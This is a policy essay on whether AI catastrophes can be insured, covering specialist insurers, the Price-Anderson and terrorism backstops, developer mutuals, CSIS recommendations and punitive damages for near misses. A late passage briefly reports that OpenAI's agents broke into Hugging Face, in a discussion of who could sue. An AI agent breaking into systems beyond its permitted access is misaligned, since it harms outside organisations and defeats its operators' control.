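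A few specialists, however, do insure AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy called aiSure, which sets a tolerable error rate by contract. Munich Re agrees on the rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm, insures customers for up to $50 million if their AI agents meet its safety standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers check them every quarter. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million for failures such as false answers.

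These limits are far too low for the companies that build the models. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Developers pass some of the risk to their customers instead. OpenAI's standard contract caps most of its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

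In October 2025, the Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. As Allen recounts, AI failed three outright and fully met only one. The three failures included maximum possible loss, because a single fault could cause thousands of claims, and information asymmetry, because customers know much more than insurers about how they use AI.

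Allen adds that AI losses have no stable average, with examples ranging from the C$812 that Air Canada paid after its chatbot misinformed a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion in a case about copied books. These are very different events, and an insurer could price them separately, as it does car crashes and medical errors. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, expect a market for AI insurance to develop as the one for hacking insurance did, and consider the worries exaggerated or unwarranted. They may well be right about ordinary claims, but the comparison with hacking is less reassuring about failures that hit many businesses at once, which could be much larger if most businesses depend on the same few models.

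### Anthropic's warning to investors

In the prospectus for its initial public offering, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI developed or used without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) describes another warning, that a single insurer or the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. Anthropic has also promised some parties uncapped compensation, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

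Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over anything left out. The warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence of who would pay for one, because the company had every reason to reassure investors and still did not claim that insurance would cover the worst case.

### Nuclear pools and the terrorism backstop

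Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers refused to cover American nuclear plants on their own. The law now requires each operator to buy as much private insurance as it can, about $500 million per site in 2024. If an accident costs more, every reactor's operator pays a retrospective premium, which is due only after the accident. Together, the insurance and premiums provide about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide who pays for any further damage.

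Reddy, a newsletter writer, argues that this arrangement gives each operator a financial reason to watch the others, and that it partly explains why the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to oversee safety. The institute began work in 1979, just after Three Mile Island, so fear of another accident probably mattered at least as much. The retrospective premium is also the same for every reactor, no matter how carefully it is run.

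The Act puts a rough price on losses up to $16 billion and leaves the rest to the public. In one official scenario, an attack on nuclear plants caused losses of more than $240 billion, 15 times what the two layers could pay.

Allen doubts that the model fits AI. About 100 reactors operate at known sites under one regulator, whereas tens of thousands of organisations with no common regulator have built AI into millions of business processes. The objection applies mainly to insuring those organisations. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and lawmakers could require those companies to share the cost of a catastrophe much as nuclear operators do.

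The terrorism backstop works differently. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Trout and colleagues write that this froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers have to offer the cover and the federal government shares their losses after a major attack. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until the industry's total losses reach $100 billion.

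Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and faces $2 billion in claims from an attack. The insurer pays the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $1.8 billion, for a total of $560 million, and the government pays the other $1.44 billion. After smaller disasters, the Treasury must recover some of what it pays through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's share, so the backstop does not price the risk of the worst losses. It moves those losses to taxpayers and, through the surcharge, to businesses that had no part in causing them. That may be fair for terrorism, because the owner of an office tower can do little to prevent an attack. But an AI developer can do a great deal to keep its model from causing a disaster, and free protection would weaken its incentive to do so.

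### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wants the government to copy one of the terrorism programme's exercises for AI. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires most insurers to calculate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malicious software disables a large cloud company for up to a week. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year, according to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

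The proposal addresses what *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A detailed scenario could alert officials to a danger that no incident database records. Insurers could also correct exaggerated fears, because they are used to estimating damage with their own money at stake.

However, insurers in this exercise calculate only what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. They also count only the losses that they and the government would have to pay. If most insurers exclude AI from their policies, their estimate of an AI disaster's cost could fall even though the damage would be just as great. An AI version of the exercise would therefore need to include uninsured losses. The government could then use it to estimate how much money might be needed, but the exercise would not provide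 that money.

### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because no outsider's money would be at risk.

Suppose five developers formed a mutual insurer that split losses equally, and an accident at one of them cost $20 billion. The other four would each pay $4 billion for a mistake they did not make. Members would therefore have good reason to inspect each other before an accident, and unlike most insurers, they would understand the technology. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research. Dattani and his co-authors,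 Trout and Rune Kvist, all work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would create the same incentive by making all the developers liable for whatever one of them could not pay. They might then voluntarily set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

A mutual with only five members can't pool much risk, and the members' models may share the same flaws. Members could also agree to lax standards, since strict ones would cost them all money. Even so, a mutual comes closer than the terrorism backstop to making developers pay for the danger they create. Allen reports that Trout and colleagues suggest an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. Victims or the public would bear any losses above that amount.

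*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private insurance, with an industry pool paying for recurring losses short of a catastrophe and the government reinsuring the rest. This would help with failures that companies can already manage by targeting an incident rate, but it would shift catastrophic losses to the public.

### The CSIS proposals

Allen makes four recommendations for CSIS:

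- The government should set up a confidential database of AI incidents and require companies to report severe ones.
- State and federal officials should agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, and insurers should declare whether each policy covers AI.
- Congress should prepare a backstop that pays only after insurers and the industry have paid their share.
- Governments should license independent organisations to check AI systems against recognised standards.

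The database, the declarations and the inspections would mostly help insurers price frequent losses. They would also reduce silent cover, which may leave an insurer with a catastrophic exposure it does not know about. Only the backstop deals directly with rare, extreme losses, and it moves the highest of them to the public.

The backstop would have a cost even in years when it paid nothing, although Allen writes that it would cost nothing if it never had to pay. If the government had a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of paying $100 billion (invented figures), a fair price for the backstop would be at least $100 million a year. Giving it away would subsidise the riskiest developers most. Charging each developer according to its risk would avoid much of this subsidy, but someone would have to estimate the risk.

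Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects to the fourth recommendation because developers would choose and pay their own inspectors. In AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, he prefers compulsory liability insurance, since an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Allen replies that the state would license the inspectors and could forbid them to own shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the inspection idea, paid for Allen's paper. Weil's alternative works only up to the policy limit, because the insurer has no financial interest in preventing losses beyond it.

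### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil makes another proposal in a 2024 paper on tort law, the law of compensation for harm. A court cannot make a developer pay after a disaster that bankrupts it or kills everyone who might sue, so Weil would have courts charge for the danger earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. The developer would compensate the accident's victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

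The extra charge would be

expected yearly harm from the catastrophe ÷ yearly chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a developer's methods carry a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, or $1 billion a year in expected harm. They also carry a one-in-ten yearly chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. Punitive damages for the smaller accident would be $10 billion, so the developer would pay an average of $1 billion a year, equal to the expected harm. It would owe the damages after the smaller accident, when it could still pay them.

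Punitive damages are the only one of these remedies that aims to charge a developer for harm too large for anyone to insure. They depend on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which precursor analysis cannot yet provide for AI. If experts disagreed a thousandfold about that chance, a court could reasonably award $10 million or $10 billion. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct and keep them in proportion to the actual harm, so legislators would probably have to change the law. A developer that expected a $10 billion penalty would also have a strong reason to hide a near miss, unless the penalty for hiding it were larger.

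Somebody also has to suffer enough harm to sue. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power for shared defences, and as of Allen's September paper OpenAI had not agreed. If OpenAI had stopped the agents before they reached another company, there would have been no victim to bring a case.

| Remedy | Does it price the tail? | Who bears the largest losses |
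|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Roughly, up to about $16 billion | Victims or the public |
| Terrorism backstop | No | Mostly the public, up to a cap |
| Carpenter's exercise | Severity only | No change |
| Developers' mutual | Up to its funds | Victims or the public |
| CSIS proposals | Only the part below the backstop | The public |
| Weil's punitive damages | Yes, if courts can estimate it | Developers in advance, but victims if it happens |

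### Does insurability mark the line?

Insurers' refusal to cover AI catastrophes suggests a simple rule: society can set a tolerable rate for a kind of failure if insurers will sell full cover for it at an affordable price, and should otherwise try to prevent it altogether. The rule makes some sense because a risk is easiest to insure when losses are frequent enough to measure, mostly independent, limited in size and possible to repair with money. Those are also good conditions for tolerating a certain rate of failure. An insurer's judgment is also worth more than a company's assessment of itself, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong.

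The best objection is that insurers decide whether they can afford to pay for a loss, not whether anyone should accept it. Airlines' insurance compensates the families when a crash kills hundreds of people, but regulators still hold aircraft makers to one-in-a-billion limits because nobody considers such crashes acceptable. An AI accident that killed 300 hospital patients could likewise be fully insured and still need to be prevented.

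Insurers also change what they cover for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger. In August 2001, many American property policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. Within months most insurers wanted to exclude it, and they offered it again after the government agreed to share the losses. Under a rule based on insurability, terrorism would have gone from tolerable to intolerable and back. Silent cover creates the same difficulty for AI, since a policy may cover a catastrophe only because the insurer never thought of it.

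An insurer's refusal to cover a risk is more informative when the insurer gives its reason. If it lacks data on how often chatbots give harmful medical advice, incident reports and outside tests may provide that data within a few years, and developers may be able to manage the failure by keeping it below a tolerable rate. If it refuses because losses from one event could exceed all the capital in the industry, better data will not make the event insurable, and the developer needs to prevent it or limit the damage in advance.
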